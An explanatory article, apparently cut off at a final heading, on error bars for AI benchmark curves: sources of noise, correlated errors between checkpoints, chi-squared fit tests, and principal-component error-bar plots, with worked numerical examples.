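# Error bars on AI benchmark curves with correlated errors: judging fit and showing the shared component

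## What does an error bar on a benchmark curve measure?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It has a fixed set of items (questions or tasks) and a rule for grading the answers, and a system's score is usually the share of items it gets right. A typical example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming ability. Epoch AI, a research group that runs this test on many models, describes the 500 items on its reference page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Each item comes from an issue filed against a real software project. The model edits the code, and automated tests check whether the edit works. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed and has estimated that 5–10% of the items are faulty, but the benchmark's size and format still make it a convenient example.

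A benchmark curve plots scores like these against an ordered quantity such as training step, model size or release date. On some curves, the points are checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive stages of training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) plots many such curves for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. On other curves, the points are finished models, often from rival companies, plotted in order of release and all scored on the same test. People use both types to judge whether progress is steady, speeding up or levelling off. That judgement depends on how far each point might be from its true value, which the vertical error bar is supposed to show.

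### From a score to an error bar

An error bar assumes there is a true value that the measured score may differ from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of items, so the true score is the model's average over that whole population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, separates two targets that evaluators often conflate: benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the items in the test, and generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar items. The random choice of items is a source of error only for generalized accuracy. Most people who look at a benchmark curve care about that target, because they want to know about programming or mathematics in general.

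The size of the error follows from the variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Take a model that gets 60% of items right, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Six items in ten lie 0.4 above the mean and four in ten lie 0.6 below it, so the variance of a single item's result is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In general it is p(1 − p), where p is the share correct. Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true value over repeated draws of the test:

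$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{500}}\approx 0.022$$

The standard error is then 2.2 percentage points. Epoch AI cites a similar real score, 59.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on all 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 items.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. One standard error on each side of the score gives a 68% interval, and 1.96 standard errors give a 95% interval, here from 55.7% to 64.3%. Charts use both conventions, so readers need the caption to tell them which one is shown. The percentage is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if one drew the test many times and computed an interval each time, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains. The paper also shows that the formula can fail. It gives a model that gets every item right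 an error bar of zero length, even on a test of 20 items, which is too few to show that the model never makes mistakes. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula works well with several hundred items and a score well away from 0% and 100%.

### Three sources of noise

The score of 60% could have come out differently for several reasons. Item noise arises because the test contains these items and not other equally suitable ones. Answer noise arises because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same item differently on another try. Training noise is the variation between models that differ only in their training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training data.

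Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance into item noise and answer noise with a standard result of probability theory, the law of total variance. Let A be the model's result on an item x, and let ε stand for the random choices it makes while answering. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]+\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

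The item term takes the model's expected result on each item and measures how much that expectation varies from item to item. The answer term measures how much the result wobbles on a single item, and averages this over the items. (Wang's own names for them are data variance and prediction variance.)

Suppose half of the population of items is easy and half is hard, and the model has a 90% chance of answering an easy item correctly and a 30% chance on a hard one. Its true score is 60%. The expected results, 0.9 and 0.3, each lie 0.3 from the mean, so the item variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The answer variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on an easy item and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on a hard one, or 0.15 on average. The item variance and the average answer variance add up to 0.24, the same figure as before. On a test of 500 items, item noise alone would give a standard error of 1.3 points and answer noise alone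 1.7. The squares of these errors add, so the combined standard error is 2.2 points.

The usual formula therefore already covers both sources, provided the model answers each item once. But the length of the bar doesn't show how much comes from each source. A model that always solves the same 60% of items and always fails the rest has no answer noise, yet its error bar is still 2.2 points. Wang found that the split also varied on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Item noise was larger at a low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, and answer noise was larger at a high temperature, but the total hardly changed.

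Separating answer variance from item variance matters because they are reduced in different ways. If the model answers every item K times and the evaluator averages the results, the answer variance falls by a factor of K, but the item variance does not change and can be reduced only by adding items. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

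Each source shows up under a different kind of repetition.

| Source | What to repeat | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Item noise | Score the same model on a fresh set of equally suitable items | The model |
| Answer noise | Have the same model answer the same items again | The model and the items |
| Training noise | Train again by the same recipe with a new seed, then score on the same items | The recipe and the items |

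The easiest way to repeat a benchmark is to have the model answer the same items again, but the resulting spread in scores is easily mistaken for the full error. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports three runs of one model with different random seeds for answering. The standard deviation was below half a point on all five tasks, which is unsurprising because the model was set to always pick its most probable output. The paper warns against reading those figures as confidence intervals, because the runs use the same items and so leave out item sampling, which it describes as the dominant source of uncertainty.

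Measuring training noise requires training the model again. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) retrained one model, changing only the seed. They kept the items fixed and removed the randomness from answering, so any spread had to come from training; the scores spanned 7.7 points. Few developers of large models can afford to do this. New items are also scarce, because a benchmark's makers normally publish the only set they have. However, the spread of results across the existing items indicates how much a new draw would change the average. The formula above relies on this, as does the bootstrap, which builds simulated tests by drawing items at random, with replacement, from the real one.

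Wang's ε can in principle include the training seed, and Wang lists training noise as a kind of prediction noise. In an appendix, Wang explains why training noise behaves differently from the randomness in answering. Random choices in answering are separate for each item, so over 500 items they largely cancel. A training seed affects all the items together, so if it produces a slightly weaker model, the chance of success drops on many items at once, and a longer test will not average the loss away. The standard error from a single trained model therefore leaves training noise out.

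These three are not the only sources of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds prompt wording and, when another AI model grades the answers, the choice of that model. Adding test items doesn't reduce these errors either, so an interval that omits them becomes more misleading as the test gets longer.

### When two points share their items

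A curve has several scores, and their errors can vary together. The covariance of two quantities measures this as the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when both tend to be high or low at the same time, and zero when they are independent. Dividing the covariance by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

In the toy test, a later checkpoint of the same model might have a 95% chance of answering easy items correctly and a 45% chance on hard ones, for a true score of 70%. A draw of 500 items should contain about 250 easy ones. If it happens to contain 265, the earlier checkpoint's expected score rises by 1.8 points to 61.8% and the later one's by 1.5 points to 71.5%, although neither true score has changed. A draw with fewer than 250 easy items would lower both expected scores.

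The covariance of the two checkpoints' results on a single item is 0.075, all of it due to differences between items. Wang obtains this from the law of total covariance, the counterpart of the law above. Once the item is fixed, the two checkpoints answer independently, so answer noise adds to each variance but not to the covariance. With variances of 0.24 and 0.21, the correlation is 0.33. If each checkpoint's result on an item were averaged over many answers, answer noise would add less to the variances but the covariance would not change, so the correlation in this simple example would rise towards 1.

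When the errors in two scores are positively correlated, the gap between the scores is more certain than their separate bars suggest. The 10-point gap between the checkpoints would have a standard error of 3.0 points if the errors were independent. With the shared items, the standard error is 2.4 points, because part of the error is common to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

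The same thing happens with finished models from different companies, as long as items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others. Miller expects a positive correlation even between unrelated models, and in Wang's item-by-item data, models of similar overall accuracy succeed and fail on much the same questions. Checkpoints of one run also share a training seed, which is another source of correlation.

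### Why the jitter of a training curve leaves out item noise

Many training curves have no error bars, so readers judge the noise by eye from how much the line jumps. Heineman and colleagues give an example from models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The highest and lowest scores over the last 30 checkpoints of training were 1.7 points apart. This variation combines answer noise with the small changes that training makes to the model between checkpoints. Wang points out that it cannot include item noise, because every checkpoint is scored on the same items.

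Suppose training stalls in the toy test, so that ten checkpoints in a row all have the earlier model's chances of 90% and 30%. Answer noise scatters their scores with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Item noise shifts all ten scores in the same direction by the same amount, typically 1.3 points. Estimating the error of their average from the scatter alone would give about 0.5 points, but the actual error is about 1.4. In the extreme case that Wang describes, where the model answers without randomness and training has converged, the curve is flat, so its scatter shows none of the error.

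Visible jitter can still be useful for judging which of two training runs is ahead on the same test, because most of the item noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For two runs that began from the same checkpoint, Wang estimated that the item noise in the difference on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the answer noise, so the jitter is a fair guide there. Heineman and colleagues also measure noise by the spread of the final checkpoints, which suits their purpose of predicting how large models will rank on a given benchmark from how small models rank. The cancellation does not help in judging how high a single curve really lies, or whether it would look the same on other items.

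Per-point error bars computed with the standard-error formula include item noise. Each stalled checkpoint would get a bar of 2.2 points on either side, which is right for that checkpoint alone. But ten such bars look the same whether their errors are independent or correlated. The full description of the errors is a covariance matrix, which has each point's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of every pair of points elsewhere. An analyst can estimate it from item-by-item results. *Plotting Correlated Data* (Koch, 2026), a paper on charts in physics, points out that ordinary error bars display only the square roots of the diagonal. A plot of N points thus shows N variances and leaves out N(N − 1)/2 correlations, which is 45 for a curve of ten checkpoints and 435 for one of thirty.

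## When do separate error bars mislead about how well a line fits?

Readers often check by eye whether a line (a straight trend, a forecast or a theory's prediction) fits a benchmark curve. Koch describes the usual rule of thumb that a line fits reasonably well if it passes through about two thirds of the 68% error bars. A correct line should miss a few, since each 68% interval has a 32% chance of missing the true value.

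The correct line passes through two thirds of the bars on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. But a reader has only one curve, and the number of bars the line hits on a single curve varies much more when the errors are correlated. With six points and independent, normally distributed errors, the correct line hits all six bars about 10% of the time and misses all six about 0.1% of the time. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, those figures rise to about 22% and 4%. Counting hits is therefore a less reliable guide to fit when errors are correlated, and it also ignores the pattern of the misses, which matters more.

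### A measure of misfit that includes the correlations

The squared Mahalanobis distance, which physicists usually call chi-squared, takes that pattern into account. It starts from the residuals, the vertical gaps between the points and the line. For independent errors, one divides each residual by its point's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference review for particle physicists, gives the general formula for correlated errors:

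$$D^2=\mathbf r^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}\mathbf r$$

Here **r** is the list of residuals written as a column, **r**ᵀ is the same list written as a row, and V⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix V. If all the covariances are zero, the formula reduces to the simple sum. Otherwise it gives less weight to patterns of residuals that the errors often produce and more to patterns they rarely produce.

The distance that counts as too large depends on the number of degrees of freedom, which equals the number of points if the line was fixed in advance. Fitting the line to the points removes one degree of freedom for each fitted parameter, so a straight line fitted to ten points leaves eight. If the line is correct, the distance on average equals the number of degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that a correct line would have a distance at least as large as the one observed, assuming normal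 errors and the right covariance matrix.

That assumption about the matrix matters because underestimated errors increase the distance, just as a wrong line does. A covariance matrix computed from item-by-item results leaves out training noise, so a correct trend through separately trained models could get a very small p-value.

Many charts report only the distance divided by the degrees of freedom, the "reduced chi-squared", and readers take a value near 1 as a good fit. Koch objects that this ratio alone does not determine the p-value. A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a p-value of 0.21 with three degrees of freedom but 0.04 with thirty. Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, stress that the ratio is also noisy for small data sets. Even for a correct line, its standard deviation is 0.82 with three degrees of freedom and 0.26 with thirty. They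 add that the number of degrees of freedom is unknown for models that are not linear in their parameters. The S-shaped curves fitted to benchmark scores are usually nonlinear in this way.

### Two lines inside every bar

Koch's main example has three points and two lines, both of which pass through all three error bars. The line closer to every point fits worse once the correlations between the errors are included, although it looks like the better fit. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 21 on three degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.0001, compared with 2.6 and a p-value of 0.46 for the other line.

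The correlations explain the reversal. The errors of the second and third points are strongly positively correlated, so the two points tend to be both too high or both too low. The closer line passes above one of them and below the other. Each gap is small, but errors correlated this way would rarely produce both at once. Because the example is artificial, the true values are known, and Koch gives their distance as 3.5. They fit slightly worse than the better of the two lines, which can easily happen with noisy data.

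Koch concludes that a chart with correlated errors should at least print each line's distance and degrees of freedom, or its p-value. (Koch also proposes a way to draw part of the correlation into the bars themselves.)

A more regular example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose six checkpoints each have a standard error σ of 2 points, and every pair of errors has a correlation ρ of 0.6. When all the standard errors and all the correlations are equal, the distance splits into two parts:

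$$D^2=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\frac{N\,\bar r^{\,2}}{1+(N-1)\rho}+\frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}{1-\rho}\right]$$

N is the number of points and r̄ is the average residual. The part with r̄ measures the misfit shared by all the points, and the other part measures how much their residuals differ. With six points and a correlation of 0.6, the denominators are 4 and 0.4, respectively. A shared misfit therefore counts a quarter as much as it would with independent errors, while differences between residuals count two and a half times as much.

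A line can run one standard error above every point, or it can run alternately one standard error above and one below. The alternating case could equally be a smooth trend with the points scattered on either side.

| Position of the line | Distance with correlation 0.6 | Distance if one ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error above every point | 1.5 (p ≈ 0.96) | 6 (p ≈ 0.42) |
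| Alternately one standard error above and below | 15 (p ≈ 0.02) | 6 (p ≈ 0.42) |

One line runs above all six points, and the other alternates between running above and below them. Both just touch the end of every bar, so a calculation from the bars alone rates them as fitting equally well. With these errors, the alternating line fits much worse, though many readers would prefer it because a good fit normally has points on both sides. The draw of items could shift all six scores together, which would account for the line above every point. Only the part of the error that differs from checkpoint to checkpoint could account for the alternation, and that part is smaller than the total error shown by the bars.

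### Trends and differences that overlapping bars hide

An error that shifts every point equally changes the height of a fitted line but not its slope. The formula for the least-squares slope shows why:

$$\hat b=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)\,y_i}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here x is the position of a checkpoint and y is its score. The weights (xᵢ − x̄) add up to zero, so anything added equally to all the scores drops out. With equal standard errors and equal correlations, each error behaves like the sum of a common part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Only the separate part affects the slope:

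$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat b)=\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

The fraction on the right is the standard error for independent errors, so a correlation of ρ multiplies that standard error by √(1 − ρ), which is 0.63 when ρ is 0.6.

Suppose the scores of the six checkpoints rise by 0.8 points per step, or 4 points in all. The 68% bars of the first and last checkpoints just touch, so a cautious reader might see no clear trend. If the errors were independent, the slope would have a standard error of 0.48 and a p-value of 0.09. With the correlation, the standard error is 0.30 and the p-value is 0.008. But the correlation also makes the height of the line less certain. The average of the six scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, twice what it would be with independent errors.

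The shared error cancels completely only if it moves every point by the same amount. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* contrasts an error in the offset, which leaves the best-fitting parameters unchanged, with an error in the scale, which can bias them. Item noise need not be a pure offset. In the toy test above, a surplus of easy items raised the earlier checkpoint's score slightly more than the later one's, so the slope changed slightly too.

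Correlations that fade with distance along the curve are more troublesome, because the errors can then drift slowly up or down and look like a trend. If the correlation is 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints, 0.36 between checkpoints two steps apart, and so on, the standard error of the least-squares slope is about a sixth larger than with independent errors. Anyone using the slope formula should therefore look at the whole covariance matrix first.

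Comparing two points on the curve works in the same way. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between two scores A and B on shared items as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

For the first and last checkpoints of the example, this gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference, compared with 2.8 if the errors were independent. Their 4-point gap is then 2.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.03) rather than 1.4 (p ≈ 0.16). If the bars marked 95% intervals, they would overlap by almost half their length, but the gap would be just as significant.

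Wang shows the effect on the two SWE-bench Verified training runs mentioned earlier, one of which scores higher at every step after the start. When Wang resampled the 500 items separately for each run, the difference was not meaningful. When Wang used the same resampled items for both runs, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Also averaging each item's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 by reducing the answer noise.

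### Contradictions between a band and a joint test

Some charts replace separate bars with a simultaneous band, which is wide enough to contain the whole true curve with a stated probability, usually 95%. The band accounts for the many chances of a miss along a long curve, but it can still mislead when errors are correlated, as two plots from economics show. *(Visualizing) Plausible Treatment Effect Paths* (Freyaldenhoven and Hansen, 2025) studies charts of a policy's estimated effect over successive periods, where a flat line at zero means the policy had no effect. The paper compares how plausible the band makes that line look with the p-value of a joint test based on the squared Mahalanobis distance.

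One plot shows simulated estimates for 36 periods. The 95% band includes zero in every period, so "no effect" looks plausible, yet a joint test rejects it with a p-value of 1.54 × 10⁻⁹. The errors are independent, so correlation does not explain the rejection. The estimates average about −0.2, and 36 independent errors would almost never fall so consistently on one side of zero. The joint test combines this evidence across periods, which a reader misses by checking the band one period at a time.

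The other plot uses estimates from a published study of a Mexican welfare programme. The joint test does not reject "no effect" (p = 0.33), even though the zero line falls outside the band, which makes "no effect" look implausible. All the correlations are positive, and neighbouring estimates have an average correlation of 0.95. A run of estimates on one side of zero is therefore weak evidence of an effect, because a single shared error could have moved them all, whereas it would be strong evidence if the errors were independent.

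A joint test can give a high p-value even when the line is wrong, because it checks for every kind of departure at once and so is less sensitive to any particular kind. In the six-point example, a line two standard errors above every point has a distance of 6, and with six degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.42. A test for only a uniform shift would have one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.014. An analyst who cares about a shift or a slope should test for it directly and choose the test before seeing the data.

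This objection does not justify the conclusion drawn from the band for the Mexican data. Freyaldenhoven and Hansen also tested the best-fitting constant effect in the same way and got a p-value of 0.36, barely higher than the 0.33 for zero. Raising or lowering the flat line therefore hardly improves the fit, and a test for a uniform shift would not have rejected zero either.

### A best fit outside the range of the points

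The best constant for the Mexican data is −0.0017, which lies outside the range of the individual estimates. Freyaldenhoven and Hansen attribute this to the strong positive correlation, combined with more precise estimates in the early periods. On an ordinary chart, a flat line that passes above or below every point looks like a mistake.

*Combining parameter values or p-values* (Lyons and Chapon, 2017) explains the same effect for two measurements of one quantity. If their errors are positively correlated, both measurements probably lie on the same side of the true value, with the less precise one probably further away. Whenever the correlation exceeds the smaller standard error divided by the larger, the best estimate lies outside the range between the two measurements, beyond the more precise one.

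For instance, suppose two measurements of the same quantity are 60 with a standard error of 1 and 63 with a standard error of 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best explanation for the gap of 3 is that both are too high, the 60 by 1 and the 63 by 4, so the best estimate is 59. This estimate is 4/3 of the first measurement minus 1/3 of the second. Its standard error is 0.9, slightly smaller than the first measurement's.

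Two benchmark scores cannot meet Lyons and Chapon's condition if each is the share of the same items that a model answered correctly in one attempt. If the shares are p and q, with p the smaller, the covariance of the results on one item is at most p(1 − q), which is less than either variance. The condition can hold when scores average many answers per item, since their errors are more strongly correlated. It can also hold when the covariance matrix includes other shared errors, such as training noise.

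An estimate outside the range of the points is therefore not in itself a sign of bias, but it is worth checking. Lyons and Chapon warn that such an estimate is sensitive to the exact values of the standard errors and correlations. Dorigo (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Ordering*, also distinguishes the legitimate case, where the covariance matrix is fixed, from a real bias that arises when the analyst builds the matrix from the observed values. A measurement that happens to come out low may then get too small an error and too much weight.

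Benchmark scores can have a version of this bias because the usual standard error depends on the score. Suppose two equally good models score 90% and 96% on separate sets of 100 items. The formula gives standard errors of 3.0 and 2.0 points. Giving more weight to the score with the smaller error, as a standard weighted fit does, produces an average of 94.2%, compared with 93% under equal weights. Near the top of the scale, the bias is upwards because scores that are high by chance get shorter error bars. Lyons and Chapon describe a remedy for such cases, which is to recompute each standard error from the fitted value and repeat the fit.

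### When the distance itself is too strict

A very strong correlation can also make the squared Mahalanobis distance misleading. Jang, Jung and colleagues (2011), in *Covariance fitting of highly correlated data in lattice QCD*, fitted a theoretical curve to four points from a particle physics simulation. The misfit was only 0.16 on one degree of freedom when measured with the separate error bars. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which uses the full covariance matrix, was 7.2, and the curve that minimised it visibly missed the points. A straight line fitted worse, with a misfit of 1.47 by the separate bars and 12.6 by the full matrix.

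This happens because the distance gives some patterns of joint error far more weight than others. One can split the errors of four points into four uncorrelated patterns, each with its own variance. The distance squares the misfit along each pattern and divides it by that pattern's variance. In these data the largest variance was more than 17,000 times the smallest, so a tiny misfit along the pattern with the smallest variance outweighed the misfit along all the others. Jang and colleagues attribute the problem to the theoretical formula, which was a good approximation but not accurate enough for such precise data. Ignoring the correlations gave a curve that looked right, but it underestimated the misfit, so the misfit no longer measured how good the fit was.

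Trend lines on benchmark curves are approximations too, so a large distance may lead to rejecting a trend that is off by only a fraction of a percentage point, which would not matter to most readers. When each model answers every item once, answer noise gives some protection against this, because it is independent from point to point and keeps the smallest variance from falling close to zero. Averaging over many answers weakens that protection, so it then helps to report the misfit in percentage points next to the p-value.

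## How does an error bar that shows the first principal component work?

A p-value measures a line's overall fit, but it doesn't show where the line fits poorly or whether the errors could plausibly have caused the mismatch. Koch's plotting method adds some of this information to the error bars. It keeps each bar's usual length but divides the bar into an inner and an outer part. The outer part represents the first principal component, the pattern of joint movement that accounts for the most variance in the points' errors. Hatching on the outer part shows which points move in the same direction in that pattern and which move in opposite directions.

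### From the covariance matrix to a split bar

The method starts from the points and their covariance matrix V. The first step divides each covariance by the standard errors of the two points involved, which turns V into the correlation matrix C. If W is a matrix with the standard errors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

$$C=W^{-1}VW^{-1}$$

Every point now has a variance of 1. Without this step, the points with the longest error bars would strongly influence which pattern became the first principal component.

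The second step finds the eigenvectors of C. An eigenvector is a list of N numbers, one for each point, that describes a pattern of joint movement. Points whose numbers have the same sign move up and down together, and points whose numbers have opposite signs move in opposite directions. The matching eigenvalue λ is the variance of the errors along that pattern. Errors along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated, so the correlation matrix is a sum of separate contributions:

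$$C=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k\,\mathbf u_k\mathbf u_k^{\mathsf T}$$

Each eigenvector **u** has length 1, so the squares of its entries add up to 1. The eigenvalues add up to N, the total variance of the N scaled points. If the errors are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. Correlations make some eigenvalues larger than 1 and others smaller. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁.

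The third step subtracts most of that component:

$$K=C-s^2\lambda_1\,\mathbf u_1\mathbf u_1^{\mathsf T}$$

The scaling factor s, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. K describes the errors that remain, and its diagonal gives the length of the inner bars. A point with standard error σᵢ, whose number in the first eigenvector is u₁ᵢ, has an inner bar of

$$\sigma_i^{\text{inner}}=\sigma_i\sqrt{1-s^2\lambda_1u_{1i}^2}$$

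on each side. Points that take little part in the joint movement keep an inner bar almost as long as the full one.

The last step is to hatch the part of each bar between its inner and outer ends. One style marks the side to which the pattern moves the point, and another marks the opposite side. Reversing the eigenvector's sign would swap the styles at every point without changing the meaning, so readers only need to compare the styles between points.

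Two points are enough to show why the direction matters. *Post-hoc regularisation of unfolded cross-section measurements* (Koch, 2022) considers two measurements, 5 with a standard error of 1.5 and 3 with a standard error of 1, whose errors have a correlation of either 0.95 or −0.95. An ordinary chart looks identical in both cases, although the same theoretical predictions fit the data very differently. A principal-component plot would have the same hatching above both points when the correlation is 0.95 and opposite hatching when it is −0.95.

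In Koch's three-point example above, the first component moves the second and third points in one direction and the first point in the other. The line that looks better but fits worse therefore passes through one style of hatching at the second point and a different style at the third.

### How much of the component to subtract

It might seem natural to subtract the whole component by setting s to 1. But the remaining errors would then have no variance at all along that pattern, and this restriction would itself create correlations. Koch wants the remaining errors to be less correlated than the original ones, so the method shrinks the first eigenvalue to a target value instead of to zero:

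$$s^2=1-\frac{\lambda_{\text{target}}}{\lambda_1}$$

Koch offers three targets. The second-largest eigenvalue is the conservative choice because it makes the first pattern no more prominent than the next one. The median eigenvalue is a reasonable starting point. The smallest eigenvalue gives the strongest visible effect, if it is not zero.

Suppose the correlations between six points fade with distance, from 0.6 between neighbours to 0.36 between points two steps apart, and so on. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are then 2.86, 1.40, 0.72, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.27. The first component moves all six points in the same direction, with the middle ones moving most.

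| Target | s² | Inner bar of the first and last points, as a share of the full bar | Inner bar of the two middle points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest eigenvalue (1.40) | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Median eigenvalue (0.58) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Smallest eigenvalue (0.27) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

A line three quarters of a standard error from a middle point would lie inside the inner bar under the conservative choice and outside it under the other two. The caption therefore has to include the target used. Koch uses the median for the artificial examples and the smallest eigenvalue for a real measurement from neutrino physics.

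Koch also distributes the software that drew the paper's plots, a Python package called NuStatTools (2024). Its function `pcplot` needs only the positions of the points, their values and the covariance matrix. The default target is the median. By default, the function adds components until they cover at least half of the total variance, so it may show more than one. In the example with fading correlations, the first component covers only 48%, so the function would draw two. An analyst who wants only the first has to set `components=1`.

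### Six points with equal correlations

The calculation is much simpler when every pair of points has the same correlation ρ. *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix* covers correlation matrices of this form and related ones, but the two facts needed here take only a few lines of algebra to derive.

The correlation matrix has 1 on the diagonal and ρ everywhere else. It is the sum of two simple matrices:

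$$C=(1-\rho)\,I+\rho\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$$

Here I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of N ones, so **11**ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Multiplying C by **1** sums each row, and every row sums to 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so **1**, the pattern in which all points move equally, is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. Multiplying **11**ᵀ by any pattern whose entries sum to zero gives zero, so those patterns have eigenvalue 1 − ρ. There are N − 1 independent patterns of that kind.

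If ρ is positive, the equal movement is the first principal component. All the other eigenvalues are the same, so Koch's three targets coincide. Shrinking the first eigenvalue to 1 − ρ means subtracting Nρ from it. Each entry of **u**₁**u**₁ᵀ is 1/N, so the method subtracts exactly ρ from every entry of C:

$$K=C-\rho\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}=(1-\rho)\,I$$

The errors that remain after removing the joint movement are uncorrelated. As in the slope formula in the previous section, a share ρ of each point's variance comes from the joint movement and the remaining 1 − ρ from the point alone. The inner bar is therefore √(1 − ρ) times as long as the full bar, regardless of the number of points.

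For the six checkpoints from the previous section, with standard errors of 2 percentage points and correlations of 0.6, the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 4 and five of 0.4. The inner bars are √0.4 = 0.63 times as long as the full bars, or about 1.3 points on each side. The method subtracts 3.6 from the first eigenvalue and leaves 0.4, because the six separate errors also contribute to the equal movement when they don't cancel out. Subtracting the full 4 would force the remaining errors to add up to zero, with a correlation of −0.2 between every pair.

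Readers can easily underestimate the shared component because the hatched stretch takes up only 0.37 of each half-bar, less than the inner part. But variances add and standard errors do not, so the shared component has a standard deviation of √0.6 = 0.77 of the half-bar. In this example, the shared component is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the separate error of about 1.3.

### Correlation lines and triangles

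In most data, subtracting one component leaves some correlation. Koch adds correlation lines to show part of it. Two lines connect the error bars of each pair of neighbouring points, meeting each bar above and below its point at a distance proportional to the size of the correlation. For a correlation of 0.6, that distance is 60% of the way from the point to the end of the bar. If the correlation is positive, one line joins the upper halves of the two bars and the other joins the lower halves. If it is negative, the lines cross. If it is zero, they merge into a single line between the points.

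The heights have an exact meaning when the errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose one knows the value yⱼ of a neighbouring point, and E stands for an expected value. The expected value and variance of yᵢ become

$$\operatorname{E}[y_i\mid y_j]=\operatorname{E}[y_i]+\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\frac{y_j-\operatorname{E}[y_j]}{\sigma_j},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[y_i\mid y_j]=\sigma_i^2\,(1-\rho_{ij}^2)$$

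If the neighbour is one standard error too high, the expected value of yᵢ shifts to the height where the correlation line meets the error bar of yᵢ. With a correlation of 0.6 and standard errors of 2 points, the shift is 1.2 points. Knowing the neighbour's error reduces the standard error of yᵢ from 2 points to 1.6.

This reading works for one pair of successive points at a time. The lines do not show the correlation between the first and third of three successive points, and readers usually cannot work it out from the two correlations shown. In a principal-component plot, the lines describe only the remaining errors in K and are attached to the inner bars. In the example with equal correlations, they become a plain line through the six points because no correlation remains to be shown.

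Koch's other addition is a pair of small triangles on each bar that mark the conditional uncertainty. This is the uncertainty left in one point when all the others are held fixed:

$$\sigma_{i,\text{cond}}^2=\frac{1}{(V^{-1})_{ii}}$$

The formula takes the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix and divides 1 by it. For normal errors, the result does not depend on the values of the other points. For uncorrelated errors, it equals the ordinary variance. With N equally correlated points it becomes

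$$\sigma_{\text{cond}}^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{(1-\rho)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}{1+(N-2)\rho}$$

For the six checkpoints, the conditional uncertainty is 0.69 of the full bar, or about 1.4 points. It is slightly larger than the inner bar because the other five checkpoints give a good but imperfect estimate of the shared error. With thirty checkpoints, it would be 0.64 of the full bar, almost the same as the inner bar.

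In NuStatTools, the base of each triangle sits at the end of the inner bar and the tip marks the conditional uncertainty. The triangles point towards the data point if the conditional uncertainty is smaller than the inner bar, and away from it if it is larger. Here they point away from it and are about a tenth of a percentage point long.

The triangles are most useful for constraints that the first component cannot show. In one of Koch's examples, the sum of ten points is known exactly, but the individual points are not. If all the correlations are equal, the correlation between each pair is only −0.11. No pattern stands out as the largest, so there is no hatching, and the correlation lines look nearly normal. But fixing nine of the points determines the tenth, so the conditional uncertainty shrinks to almost nothing.

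### Reading a line against the bars

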